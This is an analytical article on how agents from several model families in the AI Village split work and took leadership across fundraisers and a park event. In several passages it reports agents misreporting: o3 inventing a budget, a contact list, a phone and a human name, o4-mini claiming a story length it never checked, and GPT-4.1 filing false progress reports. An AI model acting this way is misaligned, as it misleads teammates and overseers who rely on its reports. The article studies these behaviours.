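# Division of labour and emergent leadership in AI agent teams that mix model families

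## What is a mixed-model agent team, and how does the AI Village run one?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. Software sends the model a description of its situation, the model replies with an action, such as a click, a typed command or an email, and the software carries out the action and reports the result to the model. Developers call this software the scaffold, which includes the prompt, tools, memory and rules for taking turns. Agents that work towards one goal form a team. A same-model team consists of copies of a single model, while a mixed-model team uses models from more than one family. A family is the models of one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and o-series, or Google's Gemini.

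Sometimes a person or a program assigns each agent a role beforehand. Otherwise, the agents have to work out who does what. Division of labour is how agents come to do different parts of a shared task. Emergent leadership occurs when one agent directs or coordinates the others although nobody appointed it. Deference means accepting a teammate's claim, plan or instruction without checking it. It is distinct from leadership because a team may defer to an agent that has never tried to direct anyone.

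Mixed teams have had less attention from the companies that build agent tools. In the August 2026 essay *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich points out that the newest features for agent teams, such as delegation to specialist subagents, depend to some degree on every agent sharing a model family. The AI Village is the longest-running public example of a mixed team. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, has run it since April 2025. Sage is the organization behind AI Digest, and the programmer Simon Willison describes it as a non-profit loosely affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

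### Computers, chat and memory

The idea for the AI Village came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress. According to Shoshannah Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* for AI Digest, he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming the process to the public. AI Digest kept the separate computers and the stream, but it started with four agents and made them a team by giving them all the same goal. That goal, described in Adam Binksmith's April 2025 launch post, *Introducing the AI Village*, was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible.

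The fullest account of the setup is also by a member of staff, Adam Binksmith. His *How the AI Village works*, a list of questions and answers from June 2026, explains that every agent gets its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account with email and documents, and a GitHub account for storing code. The GitHub accounts belong to one organisation, where the agents keep all their projects. Staff set a village goal, the task for the coming week or weeks, by posting a message in the group chat, and a reminder of it stays in each agent's prompt. After that they mostly leave the agents alone, typically sending one to four more messages to steer them in a week of 20 running hours. However, agents need staff approval before they contact people who have not written to them first.

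Each turn begins with a prompt in three parts. Staff write the first part, which describes the agent's situation and tools. The agent writes the second, which serves as its memory. The third contains the latest group chat messages, the agent's latest actions on its computer, and the reasoning it produced alongside them. The model responds by choosing one tool, for instance to click at certain coordinates or post in the chat. The Village server carries out the choice, takes a screenshot, and sends a new prompt.

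A model can take in only so much text at once, so this record of recent events cannot grow indefinitely. About every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to consolidate by writing down whatever it should retain. The server appends this note to the agent's existing memory, and a new session starts with an empty record of recent events. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to rewrite it in shorter form. Staff don't allow the rewrite to be drastically short, because an agent could otherwise erase most of its memory in one step. The memory carries over from one village goal to the next.

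Agents lose a lot of information when they compress their notes. Binksmith mentions an agent that dropped its Twitter account from its notes and never tweeted again. Kozobarich describes a loss that is harder to detect. After several rounds of compression, a note such as "I verified before reporting" remains but the doubts attached to it are gone, so the agent starts its next session with only the conclusion. Agreements about who does what can be lost in the same way, so each agent has to keep them in its own notes or find them again in the chat or a shared file.

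An agent's prompt includes its teammates' chat messages but no other record of what they do, such as their screens, reasoning or memory files. To learn more, an agent can open a shared document or a teammate's code. It can also use a history search, in which it asks a question about a range of dates and a separate model answers from the chat transcript of that period. Human viewers can see every agent's screen, memory and reasoning on the Village website. The early agents could infer little about one another. Tekofsky reports that they thought they were all working on the same machine until Day 35, when they discovered that each had its own computer.

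Agents in the Village therefore divide labour mostly by announcing what they are doing. The others can't see work that an agent starts without posting about it, and they can't tell a false report of finished work from a true one until somebody opens the file. Messages also keep arriving while an agent consolidates, so the agent can miss them. The memory file shown on AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5* page in late November 2026 contains an instruction in capitals to re-read the last ten or so chat events before claiming a task. The reason given is that a go-ahead had twice arrived during consolidation.

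### From four agents to 27

The first four agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. They ran for about two hours a day. At first, staff kept the team at four and replaced models as better ones came out. According to AI Digest's online timeline, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April 2025, o3 replaced o1 a day later, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April, which added a third model family.

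The team began to grow that summer. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Shoshannah Tekofsky's staff review of the first nine months, lists seven agents running three hours a day from July to September and ten running four to five hours a day from October to December. By then 19 models had taken part: eight from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, two from Google, and one each from xAI and DeepSeek. The Village was mixed from the start, but never evenly. In June 2026 it had more than 15 agents, still running four hours a day, and Binksmith put the cost at roughly $10,000 a month. A later version of the same questions and answers, on the AI Village newsletter's site, gives eight hours a day, from nine to five Pacific time. Kozobarich counted 27 agents in August 2026.

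The eight-hour day appears to have lasted into the autumn. Claude Opus 5, which joined on 24 July, had logged 725 active hours in 91 days by late November, or about eight a day. Its memory from 24 November lists the village goal as a census of the world's AI agents, to be mapped live. It also records that Claude Fable 5.2 is the sole lead, GPT-6 Astra is an ordinary member, and only five named agents may merge changes into the main copy of the code. This is one agent's note, and it doesn't record how Fable 5.2 became lead.

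By this time, not all the agents shared a goal. According to AI Digest's page on each model, Claude Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September with the task of writing an AI safety paper and maximising its citations, GPT-5.6 Luna was assigned to build relationships with agents outside the Village, and Claude Fable 5 was assigned to run a merchandise store for profit. Separate assignments are closer to what Kokotajlo first proposed. They also make late 2026 harder to use as evidence about teamwork, because an agent that ignores the others may be working on a different task.

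Staff now add each new frontier model from a leading developer and seldom remove one. An agent may have to leave because its developer shuts down the model. In a few cases, staff retired an agent because it could not operate the scaffold or kept disrupting the others. Tekofsky names xAI's Grok 4, which could not use the tool-calling format, and o3, which repeatedly spread invented information for months. A retired agent can return later with its memory intact.

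With so many agents in one chat, staff usually divide them between two rooms. #best holds the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and #rest holds the others. When staff opened a new goal on 25 May 2026, their message assigned Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to #best (AI Digest, 2026). With four agents from four families, #best is about as evenly mixed a team as the Village offers. Claude models are the largest group in #rest. A member list from early June, in a memory file on AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* page, shows thirteen agents there, made up of six Claude models, four GPT models, two Geminis and one DeepSeek.

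The rooms are not fully separate. According to a machine-written summary from AI Digest (2026), during a live event in June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro used the history search to follow the #best room while working in #rest. It noticed that a teammate in #best had stalled, and it removed two spam entries from a public display itself.

### The goals that matter here

AI Digest's published dataset lists about 45 village goals. Many were competitions or asked each agent to make something of its own, so they reveal little about how a team divides work. Six are more useful: two fundraisers held a year apart, two public events also held a year apart, and two goals in which the agents had a formal leader. They elected one leader and trained a model to be the other. The AI Village staff post *AIs finetune their own leader* describes how they fine-tuned that model, which means they trained an existing open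 model further on new examples. The main source for the second fundraiser is Tekofsky (2026), *More capable AI, less money raised*.

| Goal | Dates | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fundraiser | 2 April to 9 May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, later replaced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 | $1,984 for two charities (Tekofsky) |
| Story event, Dolores Park, San Francisco | 16 May to 18 June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro; GPT-4.1, then briefly o4-mini, then Claude Opus 4 | 23 people came (Tekofsky) |
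| Election of a leader | January 2026 | The Village's agents of that winter, about eleven | The agents chose a leader by vote |
| Second fundraiser | Spring 2026 | Among others Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro; Kimi K2.6 in the last days | $510 (Tekofsky) |
| Fine-tuned leader | Training from 26 May 2026; in charge 1 to 8 June | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6 | A fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 led #best in building a data dashboard (machine summary, AI Digest) |
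| Showcase at The Fold, San Francisco | 8 to 13 June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6; Claude Fable 5 in the preparations only | 15 people came (machine summary, AI Digest) |

The paired goals can be compared across years, but more than the models changed. For example, staff closed the chat to the public in the summer of 2025, so the 2026 teams worked without the visitors who had helped and distracted the first team.

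### What kind of evidence the Village gives

Tekofsky calls events in the Village "existence proofs". They show that a team of agents can behave in a certain way under certain conditions, but not how often it would, because each goal runs once. The 2025 fundraiser also had the advantage of being the first organised by AI, which a repeat would lack. Kozobarich compares the Village to an anthropologist's field site, which seems right.

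The Village's most awkward limitation for studying leadership is that it normally has one persistent copy of each model, with one memory. During a shop-running contest in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept noting errors in the user interface, and these notes led it to treat its next misclick as another system fault. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have done the same. Similarly, an agent that seems to lead may do so because its model tends to, or because it read in its notes that it was in charge last week, and observing a single copy cannot separate these explanations. An agent can bring a long history to a new task. Claude Opus 4.5, which joined in November 2025, has logged 1,643 active hours and more than 191,000 actions on its computer, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* page.

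Differences in scaffold are a smaller concern, because staff give all agents nearly the same one, with a few extra reminders for Gemini models about how to click. DeepSeek-V3.2 differs more. It cannot process images, so it works only through typed commands and sometimes has to ask a teammate to do something on screen. These requests result from that technical limit, not from its rank in the team. Staff also ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. They did not report whether the two copies took up similar roles.

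The Village has an unusually complete record. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, holds about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million steps of computer use with their screenshots. Researchers have to apply for access. A changelog gives the date of every change to the scaffold, so researchers can check whether a change in behaviour followed a change in the prompt. But the published data leave out the exact prompts, so when an agent ignores a teammate's message, an outsider can see that the message was in the chat but cannot always tell whether it was still in the text the model received.

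The accounts built on this record vary in quality. The Village website has a page for each goal and each agent. A Claude model wrote most of the prose on these pages, which carry a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. According to the dataset's documentation, the model writes these summaries from what the agents posted, without access to the computer sessions, and agents, especially older ones, misreport what they did. An agent's false claim of success can therefore end up in the summary. Simple figures can also differ from staff records. The model's summary of the 2025 event puts about 25 people in the park, while the staff count is 23.

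Staff posts deserve more trust than machine summaries where the two conflict, because staff can check the logs, but they are still accounts of a project by the people who run it. The recap of the first fundraiser has a further weakness, which Tekofsky acknowledges. Staff used software to summarise 60 hours of footage on five channels and drew their general observations from the summaries. Kozobarich writes from outside the project, though AI Digest has also published a guest post by her. The subject most needs outside analysis of the raw logs, and in November 2026 AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page was advertising grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people willing to do it.

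## How did the agents split the work of raising money?

When the first fundraiser began on 2 April 2025, nobody assigned roles to the four agents. Staff posts describe the main roles they took on. Most of the other details come from AI Digest's profile pages, which include a machine-written account of each agent and raw material such as its last memory notes and the titles of its last few computer sessions. Where the account is in doubt, the raw material at least shows what the agent thought it was doing.

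### Choosing a charity

The agents began by duplicating each other's research into charities. According to the machine-written part of AI Digest's *o1* page, o1 looked up the charities recommended by GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said it would compile a document on possible charities, according to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also went through GiveWell's recommendations, and reported a Forbes list of the charities that attract the most private donations (AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* page quotes the message). GPT-4o said it preferred the World Wildlife Fund. It then spent much of the day trying to share a Google document while the others moved on to choosing a charity, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4o* page.

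The overlap wasted little time because the agents chose a charity quickly. They settled on Helen Keller International, whose vitamin A programme saves a life for about $3,500 by the estimate they used. They later added Malaria Consortium for European donors who could not give to the first charity, according to the machine-generated summary on AI Digest's page for the goal, *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*. They set a target of $3,500 for each charity, roughly the estimated cost of saving one life.

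### The plan to split social media

Next the agents tried to divide up social media, with each building an audience on a different platform. This was the only division of labour they planned in advance, and it mostly failed. Tekofsky calls o1 the team's Reddit ambassador. Many Reddit forums accept posts only from accounts that have earned enough "karma", points that other users award, so o1 tried to collect karma by commenting. It first succeeded on about its sixth try, according to the machine summary on AI Digest's page. Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before o1 could post about the fundraiser.

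GPT-4o also tried Reddit over several days, but a network security block stopped it every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the Village's help address about the block and o1's suspension. In its last memory notes, from mid-April, GPT-4o wrote that the team was relying on platforms like Twitter because of the trouble with Reddit. The split by platform had lasted less than two weeks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully ran the Twitter campaign. It created the account and posted actively, and according to Tekofsky it was basically the only agent to keep a social media campaign going. Its best-received posts were a series about fictional mosquito executives alarmed by donations to malaria prevention, if the machine summary on the AI Digest goal page is right. It also used JustGiving to set up the first donation page, hosted a public Q&A on Twitter, sent out a press release and posted on the Effective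 Altruism Forum. Staff rated it the top performer without hesitation.

The other agents kept attempting the same publicity jobs, which suggests that they were not specialising by leaving publicity to the one that was good at it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried and failed to set up a JustGiving page while Claude 3.7 was succeeding at it. According to the machine summary, Claude 3.5 failed because it would not get past the checkbox that asks users to confirm they are not robots. Three of the four agents worked on a press release, and staff credit one with sending it. o1 spent six days trying to email a press release with a PDF attached, and kept typing the subject line into the address field. Claude 3.5 got stuck for days announcing that it would format a press release. o1 also tried to log into a Twitter account but was stopped by a block on suspicious logins, and GPT-4.1 started to create an account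 and gave up.

The question-and-answer session was a partial exception. Claude 3.7 hosted it, but GPT-4o spent its last five computer sessions, all on 14 April, preparing for it, monitoring it or answering questions. Several agents worked on the same task and at least one of them assisted, which did not happen often in those weeks.

### The helpers, the sleeper and the reporter

The donation page and the Twitter account were already running when the later models joined. o3, which replaced o1, made images in ChatGPT and in Canva, an online design tool. Sharing the images was harder, because teammates who opened a shared Google Drive file usually saw an error page. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked around this by uploading a social media banner to LimeWire, a file-sharing service, where the others could open it. Tekofsky considers this Gemini's greatest achievement of the fundraiser. This was real division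 of labour, because one agent removed an obstacle that was holding up everyone's work. It happened only in the last weeks, because Gemini did not join until 24 April.

Staff judged that GPT-4o contributed least. It paused itself on successive days for reasons they could not work out. The profile pages list 18 active hours for GPT-4o over its 12 days and 30 for o1, which started on the same date and stayed one day longer. When active, GPT-4o did minor jobs. It drafted rewards for fundraising milestones and spent days on a cryptocurrency wallet, stuck on the screen that asks for a PIN.

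GPT-4.1, its replacement, stayed awake and caused more trouble. It wrote incorrect reports of what other agents were doing, took on tasks and abandoned them, and produced Google documents that nobody used. Staff eventually prompted it to go to sleep. According to the machine-generated summary on AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* page, it posted essentially the same message more than 40 times in one half-hour near the end of the fundraiser, saying it was pausing work because o3 had locked some email drafts.

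The agents assigned almost none of this work to each other. AI Digest counts how often each agent asks another to do something, and a chart on its page for o1 covers only the seven models that took part in this fundraiser. It shows that o1 made one such request and received one. The equivalent chart for GPT-4o shows none made or received. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did most of the work, received slightly more requests than it made. Only o3 clearly made more requests than it received, and the difference was 0.4 an hour, or less than one request in a two-hour day. Agents took on jobs by announcing them, and the outcome depended on which agents could finish.

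### Four agents counting the same donations

More agents tracked the money than raised it, and Tekofsky lists duplicated tracking among the team's stumbles. According to the profile pages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed donor tracking systems, GPT-4o checked the totals on JustGiving, and GPT-4.1 copied donors' comments into spreadsheets. o3 set up its own donation tracker, according to the machine summary on AI Digest's *o3* page. Anyone could already read the totals on the donation pages.

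The repeated checking did not produce a reliable figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent four of its last five sessions, on 23 April, checking the donation pages. In its notes from that day, it recorded a combined total of $1,678, but the amounts it listed for the two charities add up to $1,704. It also counted three supporters of Malaria Consortium in one place and four in another. Some of the gifts were in pounds and euros, which may account for part of the difference between the totals.

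The broken file sharing probably encouraged the duplication, because an agent that could not open a teammate's spreadsheet had a reason to start another. According to the machine summary of the goal, on the last day nobody could open the coordination documents and o3 was the only agent that could see its own tracker. The team posted its figures in the chat, and o3 copied them into the tracker. Both Twitter accounts were suspended or inaccessible by then, so even the one successful specialist had lost its main outlet.

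The final sums were $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium. The agents' appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum that day, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists 17 supporters for the first charity and nine for the second, and puts the total at 28 per cent of the target. How the agents shared the work may have had little effect on these sums. o1's last notes, from about 15 April, record $400 raised, so if they were up to date, about two thirds of the money arrived in the next eight days. In the final 16 days, the Helen Keller page gained one supporter and $30. The 26 supporters gave $76 on average, so a few generous people could decide the result, and many of the donors came from the audience in the chat.

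### The 2026 campaign for Doctors Without Borders

The second fundraiser began on the Village's first anniversary, 2 April 2026, and raised money for the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF). The team consisted of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to AI Village's *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (2026), an appeal the agents posted on the programmers' site Dev.to. Other appeals overstated the team's size. AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* puts it at 12 members, about the size of the whole Village. By mid-April, at least, the agents in the other room were busy with a role-playing game, according to AI Digest's machine-generated summary.

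The agents chose the charity on weaker evidence than the 2025 team, which had quoted a cost per life saved. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) called MSF one of the most effective global health organisations "according to EA-aligned analysis" but did not name the analysis.

Claude Opus created the donation page and generated a promotional video. It also wrote far more than the other agents. Tekofsky found that Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for AI agents that had 37 writers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 devised marketing strategies and wrote slogans, many of them for a message board for agents modelled on 4chan. Most of the year's promotion went to other AIs rather than to people with money to give. The team hoped these AIs would pass the request on, and the *Final Countdown* appeal includes a line suggested by a human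 helper, "Tell your human to donate to MSF."

GPT-5.4 was responsible for Twitter, where it gained barely ten followers, compared with hundreds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the year before. It spent much of its time repeatedly searching the Village's history to see what the other agents were doing, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being given new tasks. According to the machine summary, GPT-5.4 also published the campaign on YouTube after a human supporter pointed out that it could open a channel, and it changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of pages when the fundraiser closed.

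Gemini 3.1 Pro reported on the campaign's progress on Dev.to and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers seem to have voted its updates down. In *New YouTube Video* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), it also offered free code reviews and custom scripts in exchange for donations. Gemini kept a list in its memory of discussion threads it must not open, because it had noticed that agents on the agent-only sites were mostly having circular conversations with each other and it wanted to avoid wasting effort. When it compressed its memory, it turned this reason into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Avoiding the threads was still a sensible way to save effort. Opus kept commenting on the same kind of site.

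Two more agents joined near the end of the campaign. Claude Opus 4.7 arrived on 17 April and wrote for ClawPrint. AI Digest's machine summaries differ on whether it produced six essays or a series of 33 posts. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* page, it admitted in one essay that donations had not changed in seven hours. Kimi K2.6 joined on 22 April. Staff could not name anything notable it had achieved, and observed that it picked up the group's bad habits, first spamming the agent message boards and then waiting.

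### Proving the appeal was genuine

The 2026 team put much of its effort into showing that its claims were true. *We hit $205 raised!* directs readers to the live data feeds of two donation channels so they can check the total themselves. One of the channels, MSF's own fundraising platform, stood at $0. The team ran a public page tracking the campaign, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) announced on the forum that the agents were also publishing the campaign's state in a machine-readable format. GPT-5.4 re-checked the donation channels before every claim it made, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* page. Kimi began by publishing five articles on "verification, trust, and auditability", according to AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* page.

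Some of this work was reasonable, because strangers have good reason to suspect fraud when an AI agent asks them for money, and a total they can check is better than four private spreadsheets that disagree. But there is no sign that the data feeds persuaded anyone to give, and articles about auditability on a site for AI agents were unlikely to reach a donor. The agents could also easily do this work without anyone's permission, which isn't true of most ways of finding donors.

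The agents kept verifying the current year's total to the dollar, but they missed the most important error, which was in the 2025 total they compared it with. They believed that the 2025 team had raised $232, a figure they had taken from one agent's profile page and treated as the whole team's result. On 10 April they announced that they had beaten it with $235 from six supporters. An admin corrected them on 14 April, and gemini-3-1-pro, in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, passed on the true total of $1,984.

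The campaign raised $510 from 17 supporters, an average of $30 each and about a tenth of the $5,000 goal on the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026). As in 2025, a few people made a large difference. Two newcomers gave up to $155, nearly a third of the total, between the post that reported $350 from 14 supporters and the donation page's count of $505 from 16. Staff attributed the drop from 2025 mainly to a smaller human audience, so the lower total is not evidence that the 2026 team shared its work worse.

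### The same jobs a year apart

| Job | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Donation page | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in parallel | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Twitter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hundreds of followers | GPT-5.4, about ten followers |
| Forum posts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Reddit | o1, suspended; GPT-4o, blocked | Closed without staff approval |
| Images and video | o3 made images; Gemini 2.5 Pro found a way to share them | Claude Opus made a video; GPT-5.4 published on YouTube |
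| Tracking donations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3, separately | A shared public page; GPT-5.4 re-checked the channels |
| Idling and busywork | GPT-4o paused itself; GPT-4.1 repeated its reports | GPT-5.4 searched the history; Kimi K2.6 waited |

A Claude model created the donation page in both years, and the GPT agents appear in the last row both times. These look like habits of a model family, but seven agents in the first year and six in the second, with only one copy of each, are too few to establish that. Other explanations could also produce the same table.

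Ability explains some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead. The parallel attempts on JustGiving are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. Two models of one family tried the same task at the same time with nearly the same scaffold, and the newer one succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had more time than its teammates because it was the only agent to stay throughout. But time alone can't explain its lead, since the donation page and the Twitter session date from the first two weeks, when all four original agents were still there.

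Ability explains the job assignments less well in 2026. A GPT model got the Twitter job, although a Sonnet had run Twitter successfully the year before and the newer Sonnet 4.6 was on the team, writing what staff considered better copy. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents reassigned the job when the account stalled at ten followers. It is unknown whether Sonnet 4.6 would have done better, since the 2025 account was a novelty and had an audience already in the chat.

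Moving first seems to have mattered because the agent that opens an account holds the password and the logged-in browser. A site may refuse a teammate who signs in from another computer, as Twitter's login check did to o1, so jobs tied to an account are hard to share or hand over. Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the first donation page and the successful Twitter account, and continued to handle publicity. By the time o3 arrived, those jobs were taken, and it turned to images, which it could make without anyone else's login. No source gives o3's reasons, so this explanation is inferred from the order of events.

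When staff replaced a model, the new one filled the same place in the team, which offers a rough test of whether roles belonged to the place or the model. If they belonged to the place, the new model should have inherited them. GPT-4.1 did carry on with the donation records that GPT-4o had been checking. o3 did not take over Reddit from o1, but Reddit had suspended the account. Tekofsky still sees some continuity between o1 and o3, because each specialised mostly in one supporting task.

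Blocked accounts best explain why roles disappeared. The 2025 plan gave different agents different platforms, but it collapsed once Reddit shut two of them out and only Twitter still worked. In 2026 all the agents faced the same barrier, a staff rule against unapproved outreach. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) explained that the rule required a request for every approach on Reddit, GitHub or the Effective Altruism Forum. Staff introduced a tool for these requests on 14 April, but a bug lost the first day's batch. Sites for AI agents needed no approval, and the team had just spent a week talking to outside agents, so most of the four agents ended up posting to the same few places and had little work left to divide.

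More capable models would not necessarily have fixed this. The missing step in both years was for someone to notice that a job was failing and give it to another agent or drop it. The machine-generated summary of o1's career says the other agents in the village quietly learned to route critical tasks around it, which would be a modest version of that step. Gemini's list of threads is another, though Gemini applied it only to itself.

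## Who took the lead in organising real events?

Neither fundraising team reassigned a job when the agent doing it was failing. This matters more when the goal is an event, because a team without a venue has nothing to invite people to. The Village's agents organised a public event in San Francisco in June 2025 and another in June 2026. Several agents did things that could be taken for leadership: they claimed a job, told teammates what to do, or finished work that the event depended on. In 2025, the agent that gave most of the instructions finished rather little work.

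### A story for Dolores Park

The agents proposed the first event themselves. After the 2025 fundraiser, they wanted to write an interactive story. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, staff gently pointed out that this was a modest aim for a team of leading models, and the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. They started on this goal on 15 May 2025.

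The four agents split the work within hours, apparently without anyone assigning roles. GPT-4.1 wrote the whole story, *Resonance*, in the group chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into Google Slides, Gemini 2.5 Pro made illustrations with an image generator, and o3 began looking for a venue. They divided the work more cleanly than at any point in the first fundraiser, since each agent had a different task and the tasks fitted together.

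The division of work partly broke down. Gemini's art never reached the slides, and after a week, on 22 May, staff replaced GPT-4.1, which had been writing the story, with o4-mini. The new agent tried to coordinate the whole project. Within minutes of arriving, it asked for an update on everyone's focus, next steps and blockers, according to the machine-written part of AI Digest's *o4-mini* page. It then told people that the story ran to about 4,500 words, although it had never opened a draft. By the same account, there was no master draft, only fragments in several documents. An admin told o4-mini, "I think you're making a bunch of stuff up", and it apologised.

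The next day, staff replaced o4-mini with Claude Opus 4. The team probably needed someone to collect the fragments, and o4-mini had started merging them into the slides, but it claimed the coordinator's job before it knew what needed coordinating. Opus 4 began by working on the story. It wrote text for the second audience vote on the plot, according to the machine summary on AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* page, and made a graphic when Gemini's browser kept crashing.

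### Twenty-six days without a venue

o3 opened the venue search with a budget it had made up. Over the next 26 days, by the staff's count, it sent one email to a venue. Sonnet sent three. Opus 4 sent four, although it joined more than a week after the search began. Both Claudes therefore did more of this part of o3's job than o3 did, and even so the whole team sent only eight emails in nearly four weeks.

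o3 did do some research. The machine-written timeline on AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* page describes it combing the city parks department's websites for free spaces. It found a hall with 280 seats that required an application 30 days ahead. Other places the team approached wanted permits or proof of charitable status.

The invented budget misled the agents who were writing the emails. Sonnet was already negotiating with one venue when it learned that the price was $7,500, and the team had no money. The agents then looked for free venues, and Opus suggested the public library in Oakland. The library didn't answer, so Opus concluded that somebody would have to phone.

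None of the agents could speak or hear. AI Digest compares the responses of the three that dealt with the problem. Opus realised that it could not make the call. Sonnet emailed staff to ask them to make it. o3 told the team that it was the one handling calls and had everything covered, though it had no phone. Sonnet's request was the only response that could have led to a call, and ten minutes later a visitor offered to make one. Sonnet would have had no reason to ask if it had believed o3.

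Staff ended the venue search on about 10 June. They told the agents to choose a public park without getting a permit and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately picked Dolores Park. It had claimed the job of finding a venue on the first day, but completed it only after staff reduced the task to naming a park.

AI Digest's count of requests between agents is consistent with this. A chart on the AI Digest page for o4-mini lists only the six agents that worked on the event, so the chart probably covers the weeks they spent on it.

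| Agent | Requests made minus requests received, per hour | Chat messages per hour |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.9 | 20.1 |
| o4-mini | +0.4 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.1 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.2 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.4 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.4 | 19.5 |

o4-mini's figure comes from a single request in its three hours of activity, so it means very little. The second column is more interesting. The agents that talked most were not the ones that directed others, and o3 posted about as seldom as the two Claudes that were taking its requests.

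The same pattern held for the rest of o3's time in the Village. It asked other agents to do something 192 times and received 51 requests, according to AI Digest. Sonnet made 24 requests in its ten months and received 116, of which AI Digest says it carried out 81 per cent. Opus 4 made four and received 40. o3's teammates carried out 71 per cent of its requests and agreed to 96 per cent, whether or not they made sense. o3 once told Sonnet to look up a 93-person contact list that had never existed, and all four agents spent four days looking for it.

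### Sign-ups, publicity and a host

Sonnet took over once the venue was settled. It made a sign-up form, fixed it when someone reported that it was broken, and advertised the event on the Twitter account it had kept since the fundraiser. The agents didn't have to compete for this job, since Sonnet already had the login and more than 400 followers.

Staff arranged for someone to film the event but left the agents to find a person to run it. Opus emailed two people from the sign-up list, and both agreed, but Sonnet had already recruited Larissa Schiavo, who answered its tweet the day before the event. Schiavo works with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Her essay is the best independent check on what AI Digest's staff wrote, because she dealt with the agents herself.

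Sonnet emailed Schiavo within 15 minutes, with the time, the place and a description of what she would have to do. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo calls Sonnet the only agent that wrote to her and "the kind of teammate I'd be delighted to have". She found o3 "a bit of a bossy boots". It kept insisting that it could phone her, or go to the park and read the story aloud itself, and at one point it claimed to have a mobile phone and to be named Olivia Zhao.

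However, she also reported that Sonnet's email promised a comprehensive facilitation guide with step-by-step instructions, which never arrived. She sent three messages, not realising that the agents were offline, and went to the park without the guide. The slides reached her at 6:08 on the evening of the event, 22 minutes before she was due there. Sonnet also overstated what was ready, but its email was about a real event, and she could act on most of the information in it.

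At the first vote, the audience's choice led to a slide that made no sense. Schiavo asked the agents for help in the chat, and they edited the slides while the audience waited. Staff say Opus corrected the story, and Opus is also credited in the machine-written timeline, but Schiavo remembers Sonnet as the most helpful. Both could be right if Sonnet was answering her while Opus rewrote the slide, though this isn't in any of the accounts.

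Two days before the event, the team thought nobody was coming until Opus checked the form and found eight sign-ups, according to the machine-written timeline. On the day, Sonnet tweeted the link to the video stream and Opus drafted backup plans. o3 produced a poster that was a solid block of yellow. Gemini checked the time zone and the team's funds, and found that the team had no money.

### Should a Claude have led the search?

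AI Digest suspects, with good reason, that the venue hunt would have gone much better with one of the Claudes in charge. The Claudes sent seven of the eight emails and made up far less than o3 did, so they could learn from setbacks such as being unable to phone. A Claude in charge would probably have found out in the first week that the team had no budget.

I'd put less weight on the "much" — the obstacles were mostly real.

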